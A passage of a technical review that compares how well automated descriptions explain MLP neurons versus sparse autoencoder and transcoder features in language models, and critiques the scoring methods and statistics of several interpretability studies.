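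Chen and colleagues' test of the units' importance has a similar problem. Removing the selected features lowered the probability of the right answer about 1.9 times as much as removing the selected neurons did. But they removed each feature by replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature, so any reconstruction error also affected the answer. They removed neurons by setting them to zero, which introduces no such error. Paulo and colleagues avoided this problem in their own interventions by adding the reconstruction error back.

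### Prompts that suit features

Neither study adapted its describer to neurons. Paulo and colleagues tested their prompt design on features. They instructed the describer to state concisely what the examples have in common and not to list possible explanations. Like the prompt that Bricken and colleagues gave Claude, this one suits units with one theme better than units with several. The describer could still combine two meanings in one sentence, as it did for the "buffer" feature, but the instructions discourage this.

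The scoring formula gives an idea of how much this could cost. Suppose the scorer makes no mistakes, and the description covers a share s of the unit's active passages and none of the inactive ones. Then

detection score = ½ × (1 + s)

Gemma's top-32 neurons have a median score of 0.59, which corresponds to s = 0.18. If a neuron with that score responds to several equally common subjects and its description names only one, naming a second would double s to 0.36 and raise the score to 0.68. Naming three in total would raise it to 0.77, above the median for either set of Gemma features. Llama's neurons have a median of 0.53 (s = 0.06), so their descriptions would need to name about ten subjects to match the scores of the model's MLP features.

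The actual gains would probably be smaller, because real scorers make mistakes and a neuron's subjects are rarely equally common or equally easy to recognise. Longer descriptions might also help some features. Still, replacing the 8B describer with the 70B one raised detection for features by only 0.04, and letting the describer name a second subject could help neurons more than that. So the small effect of the describer on features is weak evidence about what a describer designed for neurons could achieve.

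Polarity could also affect the neuron scores. Both subject models have gated MLPs, whose neurons can have strong positive or negative activations, and Transluce described the two signs separately. Paulo and colleagues report one set of scores for the "most activated" neurons. If they ranked neurons by signed value, strong negative activations were ignored, and if they ranked by absolute value, one description may have had to cover two unrelated patterns.

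The top-k rule also compares neurons with each other rather than with their own usual ranges. A neuron with generally large activations can be among the top 32 on a token where its activation is low by its own standards, while a neuron with generally small activations may be excluded even near its maximum. Keeping only the strongest 0.2% of each neuron's activations would make it equally sparse without this problem.

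These choices may help explain why Llama's neurons score close to chance here, even though Choi and colleagues could predict the strongest activations of many neurons in the chat version of the same model. The two results are compatible because the test text, scoring method and describer all differ. Near-chance scores from a prompt designed for features are not good evidence that Llama's neurons have no useful descriptions. Scoring Transluce's descriptions with detection and fuzzing, on the same passages used for Llama's MLP features, would show how much of the gap between neurons and features remains.

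## One pipeline for both, nearly level (Ye and colleagues, 2025)

A second study, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), put neurons and SAE features through one pipeline and found almost no gap in their scores. It covered every layer of GPT-2, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the middle of Llama, SAE features averaged 0.817 and neurons 0.807, counting only the ten most active neurons on each token. In the same model, Paulo and colleagues had found that MLP features scored 0.26 higher than the most active neurons in detection.

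The new scores come from *SAEBench*, a suite of tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built to compare SAEs with each other. Ye and colleagues also applied it to neurons.

### An MLP layer as a ready-made dictionary

SAEBench needs two things from a unit: an activation, and a direction that the unit contributes in proportion to it. An MLP neuron already has both. The output of the layer is

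MLP(x) = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ + b

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, vᵢ is its output vector and b is a constant. An SAE rebuilds its target in the same form, as a weighted sum of learned directions. Ye and colleagues take this view from work by Geva and colleagues in 2021, who read the layer as a key-value memory. A neuron's input weights are a key that matches some pattern in x, and its output vector is the value that the layer retrieves when the pattern is present.

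The simplest version of this dictionary uses all the neurons as they are. The top-k version keeps the ten activations with the largest absolute value on each token and sets the rest to zero. Ye and colleagues also tested a normalised form of each, which rescales every output vector to length 1 and multiplies the neuron's activation by the vector's original length. Without this step, a neuron with a long output vector could look less important than it is.

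All versions count only positive activations as activity. Gemma and Llama have gated MLPs, so a neuron with a strongly negative activation can take one of the ten places on a token and still count as inactive there. The scores therefore cover only each neuron's positive activations.

The SAEs came from public collections and reconstruct the output of the same MLP layers, with about 16,000 features for the Gemma models and 32,000 for Llama. Ye and colleagues also used a transcoder for Gemma 2 2B. The neurons and features are therefore more closely matched in location than in the Claude 3 Sonnet study, which compared MLP neurons with residual stream features.

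### The description scores

These are the averages for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Units | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.782 ± 0.274 | 0.817 ± 0.272 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 ± 0.270 | |
| All neurons | 0.710 ± 0.246 | 0.751 ± 0.248 |
| All neurons, normalised | 0.706 ± 0.255 | 0.749 ± 0.245 |
| Top-10 neurons | 0.772 ± 0.276 | 0.807 ± 0.267 |
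| Top-10 neurons, normalised | 0.773 ± 0.269 | 0.807 ± 0.256 |
| Neurons of an untrained model | 0.679 ± 0.248 | 0.656 ± 0.237 |

The test is a form of detection with 14 passages per unit, and the score is the share that the scorer labels correctly. According to Karvonen and colleagues, two of the passages are the unit's strongest, two are sampled in a way that favours strong activations, and ten are random. If the random passages are all inactive, a scorer that rejects every passage without reading the description gets 10/14, or 0.714. Gemma's neurons score no better than that unless the top-k rule is applied, and the untrained neurons score worse.

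Ye and colleagues describe the setup slightly differently, with two active passages out of 14 and GPT-4o as describer and scorer, whereas SAEBench's own settings use GPT-4o-mini. With only two active passages, a scorer that rejected every passage would get 12/14, or 0.857, which is higher than the score for any kind of unit. The version with four active passages therefore seems more likely.

The ± figures in the table are much too large to be two standard errors of the mean over several runs, which is how Ye and colleagues define them. They make every difference in the table look negligible, and the paper concludes that no substantial difference exists. SAEBench samples 1,000 units, and a standard error of 0.137 over 1,000 units would require a standard deviation of 4.3, but scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. Variation between runs doesn't explain the figures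 either. Normalising multiplies all of a neuron's activations by one constant, which doesn't change when the neuron is active, so the normalised scores for all neurons are in effect repeat measurements. They differ from the originals by only 0.004 in Gemma and 0.002 in Llama.

The ± is most probably twice the standard deviation across individual units, which would make the standard error of each mean about 0.004. The SAE's lead of 0.010 over the top-10 neurons would then be about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, so it could be chance in either model alone. Its lead of 0.066 to 0.072 over all neurons would be too large to be chance. On their poster, Ye and colleagues call the improvements from SAEs and transcoders "observable but minimal", which describes the top-10 comparison well but the comparison with all neurons less well.

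Near-parity thus depends on the top-k rule, which does not always help. Ye and colleagues also tested Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose MLPs are not gated, with and without the rule. Keeping the top ten raised the smallest model's score from 0.727 to 0.766 but changed each of the six larger models' scores by at most 0.008. Neuron scores in those six stayed between 0.69 and 0.74, close to what a scorer gets by rejecting everything.

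### How much of the layer the descriptions cover

Under the top-k rule, the ten neurons kept for each token reproduce only 16% of the variance in the output of Gemma's layer and 24% in Llama's, while the SAEs reproduce 70% and 59%. All the neurons together reproduce the output exactly, because they make up the layer, but their descriptions are then hardly informative in Gemma. So the top-10 neurons have descriptions almost as good as those of the SAE features, but they account for much less of the layer's output.

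In sparse probing, a simple classifier uses a few selected units to detect a known property of a text, such as its sentiment. In Gemma, it was right 85% of the time with SAE features, 83% with all neurons and 77% with the top-10 neurons. The neurons of an untrained model reached 80%, so accuracy on this test is weak evidence of what the units have learned.

Neurons did better than features on absorption, which occurs when, for example, a feature for words that begin with S fails on some of those words because a more specific feature has taken them over. The absorption score (lower is better) was 0.087 for Gemma's SAE and 0.000 for its neurons. But the untrained neurons scored 0.007, so a low score does not show that a unit is good.

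SAE features most clearly outperformed neurons at removing a false association from a classifier, such as one between gender and profession. They scored 0.170 in Gemma and 0.219 in Llama, while every version of the neurons scored 0.05 or less. Ye and colleagues give this result little weight because the scores vary greatly with the number of units removed. Another test measured whether an edit could change one fact about a city or person without changing the others. Edits to every kind of unit mostly left the other facts alone but almost never changed the intended one.

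### One person's ratings

One of the authors also rated 200 units from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, 50 of each kind, in random order and without knowing where each came from. The rater saw the ten texts that activated each unit most strongly and placed the unit in one of three groups. These included "superficial" units, which respond to a surface pattern such as a particular word, and "conceptual" units, which respond to an idea that spans several tokens.

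| Units | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top-10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE features | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Ye and colleagues emphasise the conceptual units, which are about equally common across the kinds of unit compared. But with 50 units of each kind, a count of 9 is compatible with a true share of about 10% to 30%, so the ratings could easily miss a moderate difference. The transcoder does stand out, because the rater could interpret 27 of its features but only 14 of the ordinary neurons. That difference is nearly three standard errors and comes mostly from superficial features.

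The rater could not interpret 70% of the SAE features, which is also surprising given how highly features were rated in *Towards Monosemanticity*. However, the two studies used different models and dictionaries, and the earlier rater also saw weaker activations.

In another task, the rater guessed the origin of each unit, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Accuracy was 86% for ordinary neurons, 28% for top-10 neurons, 13% for SAE features and 18% for transcoder features. Ordinary neurons were recognizable by their small and highly variable activation values, a clue that the top-k rule removed. To this one rater, at least, top-10 neurons and features looked alike where they activated most strongly.

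### Units from untrained models

The last line of the table of description scores is a control, for which Ye and colleagues ran neurons from MLP layers with random weights through the same pipeline. These neurons scored 0.679 with Gemma's architecture and 0.656 with Llama's. Ordinary trained neurons scored only 0.031 higher in Gemma and 0.095 higher in Llama.

SAE features score 0.103 higher than the untrained control neurons in Gemma and 0.161 higher in Llama, and the top-10 neurons close at least 90% of that gap in both models. But the control has no top-k version. The top-k rule raised the trained neurons' scores by about 0.06 and might also raise those of untrained neurons, in which case less of the top-10 neurons' score would be due to training.

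For SAE features, the matching control is a dictionary trained on an untrained model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Heap, Lawson and colleagues, ran that experiment on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of each model in five conditions:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
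- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random ones of the same average size and spread;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the input vector at every occurrence of a token.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The score was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the scorer rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. Features from the three kinds of random model scored about as well as those from the trained model. Only the noise condition scored clearly worse, and Heap and colleagues had expected it to score at chance.

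The noise condition keeps the trained weights and destroys the link between a token and its vector, while the random models keep that link and destroy everything learned in the layers. The link evidently matters more for the score. If an input x is a sum of a few directions out of many, x = Dz with z mostly zero, then multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

which is a sum of equally few directions. A random layer can thus pass on the sparse structure of its input, and an SAE can find it there. Heap and colleagues show in small artificial examples that random networks may even make such structure sparser, but they leave open which effect dominates in a transformer.

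As with the shuffled model of Bricken and colleagues, the features found in random models are mostly simple. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of a feature's activity over the vocabulary,

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

where p(v) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token v. A feature that is active only on one token has H = 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has H = 2.08. In the trained model, entropy rose with depth. In the random models it stayed low. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

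One feature from a random version of Pythia-6.9B has "Stark" as the active token in all its printed examples, whether the text is about Mississippi's Starkville or Tony Stark. Its description, however, is about nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. A unit can therefore get a bad description even when one word would describe it, and a low score would then be due to the describer.

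The description score was also insensitive to how well an SAE represents the model. On Pythia-1B, a very small SAE with four active features per token reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the standard SAE, but its description scores were similar.

Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs learn something specific to trained models. A lead over neurons is not enough either. An SAE can score highly by finding single-token features that exist even in an untrained model, whereas nothing aligns that model's neurons with individual tokens. Features might therefore beat neurons there too. Neither study scored both kinds of unit in an untrained model, so it is unknown how much of the usual lead arises this way. The untrained SAE that Paulo and colleagues used as a baseline doesn't settle this, because its near-chance score shows that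 the SAE needs training, but not that the model does.

### Why EleutherAI found a gap

Both matched comparisons used detection, and both included Llama 3.1 8B, so their different results can't be due to the general method or the subject model.

| | Ye and colleagues | Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | One middle layer per model in the detailed results | Not given for neurons |
| Llama dictionary | 32,000 features, MLP output | 262,000 features, MLP output or residual stream |
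| Neurons counted per token | 10 | 32 or 256 |
| Active test passages | 2 strongest, 2 from a draw favouring strong activations | 100, ten from each tenth of the activations |
| Inactive test passages | 10 random | 100 without activity |
| Describer and scorer | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Average | Mean | Median |
| Llama's MLP features | 0.817 | 0.79 |
| Llama's neurons | 0.807 | 0.53 |

The scores are on different scales, since one test has mostly inactive passages and the other equal numbers. Let s be the share of active passages that the scorer accepts and f the share of inactive ones that it wrongly accepts. With four active and ten inactive passages,

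SAEBench score = [4s + 10(1 − f)] / 14

while EleutherAI's detection score is ½(s + 1 − f). A score of 0.807 for Llama's top-10 neurons means that s = 0.32 + 2.5f. As neither share can be below 0 or above 1, the same answers would give a detection score between 0.66 and 0.86. The corresponding range for SAE features is 0.68 to 0.87. EleutherAI's 0.79 for features falls inside its range, but 0.53 for neurons is far below. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the neurons, whose descriptions really did work better in the test that Ye and colleagues used.

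The unequal mix could still hide part of a gap, because a given false-alarm rate lowers the score more in SAEBench than in a balanced test. If the scorer accepted 25 percentage points more of the active passages with feature descriptions than with neuron descriptions, and 10 points more of the inactive ones, features and neurons would tie in SAEBench, but features would lead by 0.075 in a balanced test.

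Several of the other differences are too small to explain the rest. When Paulo and colleagues reduced k from 256 neurons to 32, detection rose by 0.02 in Gemma and not at all in Llama. Ye and colleagues likewise found that description scores fall as k rises, but going from 32 to 10 would have to matter far more than going from 256 to 32. An SAE one-eighth the size scored 0.04 lower in Gemma, and Llama's dictionaries differ by the same factor. Karvonen and colleagues also found that description scores generally rise with dictionary size. Judging by the quartiles, using means instead of medians might take another 0.06 off EleutherAI's gap in Llama. Together these adjustments would reduce the gap from 0.26 to about 0.14, still many times 0.010.

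The describer and the layer are harder to rule out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was barely better than Llama 70B at describing features, but GPT-4o may be better at covering a neuron's several meanings in one description. Paulo and colleagues found that feature scores barely change with depth after the first few layers, and Ye and colleagues report that SAEs were slightly but consistently ahead. Neither result shows how EleutherAI's neuron scores depend on the layer.

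SAEBench's choice of inactive text may have lowered the features' scores. Its passages are 128 tokens long, and Gemma's SAE has about 100 of its 16,384 features active at once, so the average feature is active on 0.6% of tokens. If activity were spread evenly, 54% of random passages would activate the average feature at least once, compared with 13% for the average top-10 neuron. The real figures are lower because most features are rarer than the average and activity comes in clusters. If the benchmark labels every random passage inactive, a good description of a common feature will lose points for correct predictions of activity.

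The largest untested difference is the strength of the activations in the active passages. EleutherAI's scoring counts a passage as active if any non-zero activation survives the top-k rule, however weak, while SAEBench draws nearly all its active passages from the upper part of the activation range. EleutherAI has an option to highlight only tokens above a chosen share of an exemplar's maximum, but that affects what the describer sees, not which passages count as active in scoring.

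Suppose a scorer accepts 90% of passages from the strongest tenth of a unit's activations, whether the unit is a neuron or a feature. It accepts 10% of passages from the other nine tenths for the neuron and 60% for the feature, and wrongly accepts 5% of inactive passages for both. The neuron would score 0.57 and the feature 0.79 on EleutherAI's test, close to the real medians for Llama. Now suppose that three of SAEBench's four active passages come from the strongest tenth. The neuron would score 0.88 and the feature 0.91 on that test. The gap shrinks from 0.23 to 0.04 even though the units and descriptions are the same in both tests.

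Neither group scored its neuron descriptions separately at each level of activation, so this remains an inference. But it agrees with Shabalin and Piotrowski's test, which used no descriptions and found that neurons did worse than transcoder features only when the test included weaker activations as well.

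## Several description methods tried on both kinds of unit (2025–2026)

One description method can show whether neurons or features score higher, but not whether a better method would change the gap. For that, researchers have to try at least two methods on both kinds of unit and compare the gains:

(neurons, better method − neurons, plain method) − (features, better method − features, plain method)

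Statisticians call this quantity an interaction. It should be positive if good descriptions let neurons score as well as features. If it is zero, the gap between the two scores will not change, even if both rise a lot.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, come closest to measuring description quality separately from unit quality. They tested 2,560 MLP neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 80 from each layer, and several thousand SAE features from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small.

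### Descriptions from inputs and from outputs

GPT-4o-mini wrote all the new descriptions from three kinds of evidence. The first, which is the usual kind, was the text that activates the unit most strongly. The second was vocabulary projection, which multiplies the vector a unit adds to the residual stream by the model's output matrix. This gives every token a score, and GPT-4o-mini saw the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. For the third, the researchers fixed the unit at a high activation while the model read 32 random prompts, and listed the tokens whose scores changed most.

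The text that activates a feature and the words its vector promotes can lead to quite different descriptions. One feature is active on text about bids and offers, but its vector promotes the word "war". Together, these suggest a feature for phrases like "bidding war" and "trade war".

In the input test, a model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five unrelated ones. The description passes if the unit's peak activation is higher on average in the first five. In the output test, the researchers amplify the unit while the subject model continues openings such as "I think", and do the same with two random units. A judge model then picks the set of texts that fits the description, so guessing succeeds 33% of the time.

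The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed. The margins of error are at most 2 points for neurons and 3 for features.

| Source of the description | Neurons, input | MLP features, input | Residual features, input | Neurons, output | MLP features, output | Residual features, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top text | 85.6 | 56.4 | 30.3 | 36.9 | 49.6 | 71.8 |
| Transluce's describer | 89.8 | | | 39.0 | | |
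| Vocabulary projection | 71.2 | 20.2 | 18.2 | 45.8 | 48.2 | 64.2 |
| Token changes | 74.0 | 25.4 | 21.4 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 72.0 |
| All the evidence in one prompt | 86.2 | 62.7 | 36.0 | 41.8 | 51.6 | 71.2 |
| Three descriptions joined | 84.9 | 39.1 | 28.5 | 44.6 | 55.5 | 75.4 |

All the features in the table come from Llama-3.1-8B, the base version of the model whose neurons they tested.

### Why neurons pass the input test so often

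Neurons do far better than sparse features on the input test, the opposite of what EleutherAI found. Much of the lead probably comes from the pass mark, which requires the right set of sentences to score higher than the other set. A neuron has some activation on almost every token, so the two sets will differ and even a useless description will pass about half the time. With a useless description, a sparse feature is usually inactive on all ten sentences, so the sets tie at zero and the description fails. Pass rates for features can be as low as 6%, the result for vocabulary projection on GPT-2 Small's MLP layers.

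A rough correction is possible. Suppose that a share q of descriptions are good and always pass, and the rest pass with probability c. Then

pass rate = q + (1 − q) × c

With c at 0.5 for neurons and 0 for features, top text gives good descriptions for 71% of neurons and 56% of MLP features, which narrows the gap from 29 points to 15. The remaining gap could still be due to the test, because any difference in the right direction counts as a pass. A neuron slightly more active on code than on prose will pass with the description "programming".

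The interaction between description method and unit type is easier to interpret than the gap between neurons and features. The share of descriptions that fail is (1 − q)(1 − c), so c cancels out of the proportion of failures that a new method removes. Putting all the evidence in one prompt removed 4% of the failures for neurons, 14% for Llama's MLP features and 8% for its residual features. It removed 11% for Gemma's MLP features and 23% for its residual features. This method seems to help features more than neurons, though the change for neurons is within the margin of error.

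Transluce's describer removed 29% of the neurons' failures, more than any combination of evidence did for Llama's features. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues had Transluce's descriptions only for neurons, so this result can't be used to measure the interaction between description method and unit type.

### Output descriptions help some neurons more

The output test is fairer in one respect, since guessing gives the same score for both kinds of unit. Descriptions based on top text score much higher for MLP features (49.6%) than for neurons (36.9%, barely above chance). Vocabulary projection raises the neurons' score by 8.9 points and lowers the features' by 1.4. This narrows the gap from 12.7 points to 2.4, a change roughly twice its margin of error.

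This is the best evidence in the study that a different method can help neurons more than features. It fits the idea that some neurons have a simple effect on the output but a messy set of inputs. The result is less clear with the other methods. Joining the three descriptions adds 7.7 points for neurons and 5.9 for Llama's MLP features, but it adds 14.8 for features in Gemma's MLP layers. The neurons and features also come from different versions of Llama, and additional training could have changed how an amplified unit affects the text.

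Output evidence can also help activate features that other comparisons leave out. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested 1,850 Gemma features that Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions, listed as dead. With about 1,600 prompts per feature, built from the features' output tokens and descriptions, they activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in the MLP layers. Most needed only a start marker and one token. Some "dead" features are therefore inactive only on the usual text, although activity on such odd prompts doesn't prove that they have a clear meaning.

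### Several descriptions for each unit

As with EleutherAI's prompt, limiting each description to one subject is a greater disadvantage for a neuron with several meanings than for a feature with one. Allowing several descriptions should therefore help neurons more, which would give a positive interaction.

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) produce five descriptions of each unit. They take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% by average activation, sort them into five clusters by meaning, and ask Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe each cluster. To score a description, they generate ten texts about its subject and compare the unit's average activation on them with its activation on 1,000 control texts. The score (AUC) is the probability that a text about the subject activates the unit more than a control text does.

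| Units | Best of five | Average of five | Earlier single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The earlier descriptions come from OpenAI for GPT-2 XL and from Gur-Arieh and colleagues for the rest. The best of the five new descriptions scores 0.21 and 0.16 higher than these for the two sets of neurons, but no higher for the features. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons give more reliable interpretations than SAE features.

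I would expect that conclusion to weaken under a different scoring rule.

Taking the best of five descriptions raises scores even when the descriptions are wrong. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL's neurons descriptions written for other neurons, the best of five averaged 0.65, while the average description scored 0.52. A typical description from the new method scores 0.65, about the same as the 0.64 for OpenAI's method, which had only one description per neuron.

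The formula may also put sparse features at a disadvantage. As printed, it counts ties as zero, whereas the standard version counts them as half. If a feature is inactive on all the control texts and active on six of the ten texts about its subject, the printed formula gives 0.60 and the standard one gives 0.80. Ties could explain why Gemma's features average 0.43, which would otherwise be worse than guessing.

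Exemplars are also a problem for rare features. If a feature is active in one excerpt in 1,000, about 900 of the 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% will not activate it, and some clusters may be unrelated to it.

A second measure in the same study reverses the ranking. It divides the difference in average activation by the spread among the control texts, and averages 6.0 and 5.3 for the two sets of features but 3.0 and 1.2 for neurons. These averages are very noisy, and a feature that barely activates on the control texts can get a huge value. Neither ranking is secure, because the study tested 60 units or fewer per model and took neurons and features from different models.

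The scores also don't measure coverage, the main benefit of having several descriptions. Because the test texts come from the description, one that covers only one of a unit's five subjects can get a perfect score. Five descriptions of the same subject would score as well as five that together cover every subject. A test of coverage would have to score the whole set together, on text sampled from the unit's activity.

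### Counting the length of the account

*NeuronScope* also splits a neuron's behaviour into several descriptions and improves each one separately. GPT-4o proposes eight new versions per round for up to five rounds, and the method uses the simulation score to choose which to keep. This raised the average score by about 0.05 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.09 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.10 in Qwen3-4B. These gains compare refined with unrefined descriptions, so they don't show whether several descriptions explain a neuron better than one. The study covers only neurons, and only the 200 most frequently active ones in each layer.

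Llama's neurons received about five descriptions each on average. A layer has 14,336 neurons, so describing all of them at that rate would take about 71,000 descriptions. The Llama dictionaries that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used have about 32,000 features per layer. If five descriptions per neuron only matched the score of one per feature, the neurons would have needed more than twice as many descriptions in total. Feature descriptions, however, cover only what the dictionary reconstructs.

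Several descriptions don't always mean several meanings. One Llama neuron has three descriptions: the town name "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions, and any populated place in the world. These are guesses about one subject that differ in breadth. Another neuron has six descriptions, all about programming, and two of them are about the start of a comment. Counting each description as a separate meaning would make such neurons look more polysemantic than they are.

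### Describers built for features

Methods for describing features have also improved. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) have GPT-5 form several hypotheses from the text that most activates a feature, write sentences to test them, and revise or reject each one based on the feature's actual activations. Ordinary prompting described one feature as "English negative contractions", but "won't" and "don't" did not activate it. The revised description covers only "can't".

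Both methods used the same model and exemplars, and were tested on ten features from each of four layers in three models. Averaged over the twelve layers, the share of newly written sentences that strongly activated the feature rose from 0.30 to 0.59. Simulation scores rose less, from 0.64 to 0.71. The first measure closely resembles the feedback the method uses to revise its descriptions, so simulation scores are probably a better guide to the general improvement.

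He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, train a describer that is given no exemplars. Instead, they insert the feature's vector into the describer's activations. They first train it to reproduce Neuronpedia's descriptions. It then writes several candidate descriptions for each new feature, and further training favours those that lead to sentences on which the feature activates strongly. The table averages their results over two layers in each of three models.

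| Describer | Sentences that activate the feature (%) | Input test (%) | Output test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 27.4 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 43.0 | 68.2 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 40.5 | 70.6 | 62.5 |
| Trained describer | 48.6 | 73.5 | 67.1 |

Both tests come from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. On the input test, most of the gain comes from replacing GPT-4o-mini with a stronger model. Training adds another 3 points over GPT-5 on that test and about 5 on the output test. Description length may contribute here too, because each extra detail is another chance for a generated sentence to activate the feature. In one printed example, the trained describer names a programming language, a library, a file, a class and two concepts, while the default description mentions only coding syntax and web development.

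Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, also train a model to describe features from their vectors. After training, its descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3% of 1,000 test features, up from 1.6% before. The increase shows that the model learned the task, but not that it improves on standard prompting, because standard prompting produced the Neuronpedia descriptions. The paper does not directly compare its method with the one in *SAEExplainer*, which uses different models and whose trained describer was not public.

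### Gains for neurons and for features

The separate studies allow a rough estimate of the interaction. Compared with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 removed 31% of the features' failures on the input test, and the trained describer removed 38%. Transluce's describer removed 29% for neurons, against the same baseline. In Gemma 2 2B, refinement raised simulation scores by 0.09 for neurons and 0.07 for features. The studies used different layers, test text and scoring models, so small differences between these gains mean little. But these results show no sign that better describers help neurons much more than features.

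They do show why comparing Transluce's neuron descriptions with Neuronpedia's default feature descriptions would be misleading. The neurons would have a trained describer and the best of 25 drafts, while the features would have one draft from a small prompted model. The early comparisons may have favoured features by using prompts that suited them, and this one would be confounded in the opposite direction, favouring neurons. In the results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, it would widen the neurons' lead over Llama's MLP features on the input test from 29 points to 33, with the extra 4 points coming entirely from the describer.

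The table shows which combinations researchers have tested.

| Description method | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with top text | Tested | Tested |
| Output evidence, alone or combined | Tested | Tested |
| Five descriptions from clusters | Tested | Tested, in other models |
| Transluce's trained describer | Tested | Empty |
| *NeuronScope* | Tested | Empty |
| *SAGE* | Empty | Tested |
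| *SAEExplainer* | Empty | Tested |
| *SAEVerbalizer* | Empty | Agreement with earlier descriptions only |

In the table, every describer built or trained for one kind of unit has an empty cell for the other. The first two rows have entries for both kinds, but the neurons come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the features come from other models, including that model's base version.

Some of the empty cells would be easy to fill. *SAGE* needs only exemplars and a way to measure activations, both of which are also available for neurons. The two describers that take vectors as input could be given a neuron's output vector, though they might handle polysemantic neurons badly. When Meng and colleagues inserted the vectors of a feature for love and a feature for coffee together, their model wrote "love of coffee". A description of a neuron that responds to two unrelated subjects could similarly merge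 them into one subject that the neuron doesn't represent.

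## Comparisons that use no written descriptions (2026)

A low score may be due to the describer, so one remedy is to compare units without descriptions. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder features by asking a judge model to sort passages by the unit they activate. Arora and colleagues counted how many units a model needs for a task, using neither a describer nor a judge. In both studies, neurons matched features only under certain conditions.

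### Sorting passages between two units

The sorting test, or sort eval, comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary results. The judge, Claude 3 Haiku, sees the passages that most strongly activate each of two features, with activation values for the top tokens. It then decides which feature one more passage is more likely to activate. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test was meant to show whether a feature's strongest passages predict which other passages activate it, and whether related features in a dictionary can be told apart.

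To validate the test, Anthropic checked that scores improved as SAEs got better at their training objective. This is some evidence that the test can rank SAEs, but little evidence about whether it treats neurons and features equally.

Shabalin and Piotrowski reused the prompt with a newer judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. In each trial, the judge is given ten passages from each of two units, plus a held-out passage from one of them. Each passage has up to 40 tokens around the unit's peak activation. Both the neurons and the features come from Gemma 3 4B, and the positive and negative sides of a neuron count as separate units.

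The ten passages are either the unit's strongest ("top sampling") or one from each tenth of its recorded activations ("quantile sampling"). With top sampling, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. With quantile sampling, they fell noticeably behind. There were 500 trials per condition, so at an accuracy of 90% the standard error of one score would be

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

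and the test would often miss a difference of less than about 4 points. "Level" therefore allows for a small gap.

No describer was involved, so bad descriptions cannot explain why neurons did worse with quantile sampling.

However, the "whole range" means something different for the two kinds of unit. For neurons, it includes only activations that pass a top-k rule. The layers of Gemma 3 4B have 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units after splitting by sign. With k = 64, the average unit is active on

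64 / 20,480 ≈ 0.31% of tokens

In one public transcoder for the same model, about 47 features are active per token, out of roughly 175,000 that are ever active in the layer measured. The average feature is active on 0.03% of tokens, about a twelfth as often as the average neuron, so quantile sampling would draw a neuron's passages from a much larger share of the text. Keeping only the top five or six neurons per token would make the rates equal and might remove part of the neurons' disadvantage.

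### A polysemantic neuron can still pass

A high sort score does not show that a unit has a single meaning. Suppose a neuron responds to m unrelated subjects, all equally common. A perfect judge can place the held-out passage if at least one of the neuron's ten displayed passages is about the same subject, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − 1/m)¹⁰

For five subjects this is 0.89. If the judge guesses the rest of the time, the neuron scores about 0.95, almost as high as a unit with one subject.

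*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapts a stricter test, intruder detection, from earlier work on topic models. The judge sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the unit, all within the same tenth of its activation range. The fifth, the intruder, activates other units but not this one. The judge has to find the intruder, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. Active tokens are highlighted in the four passages, and random tokens are highlighted in the intruder so that the highlighting doesn't give it away.

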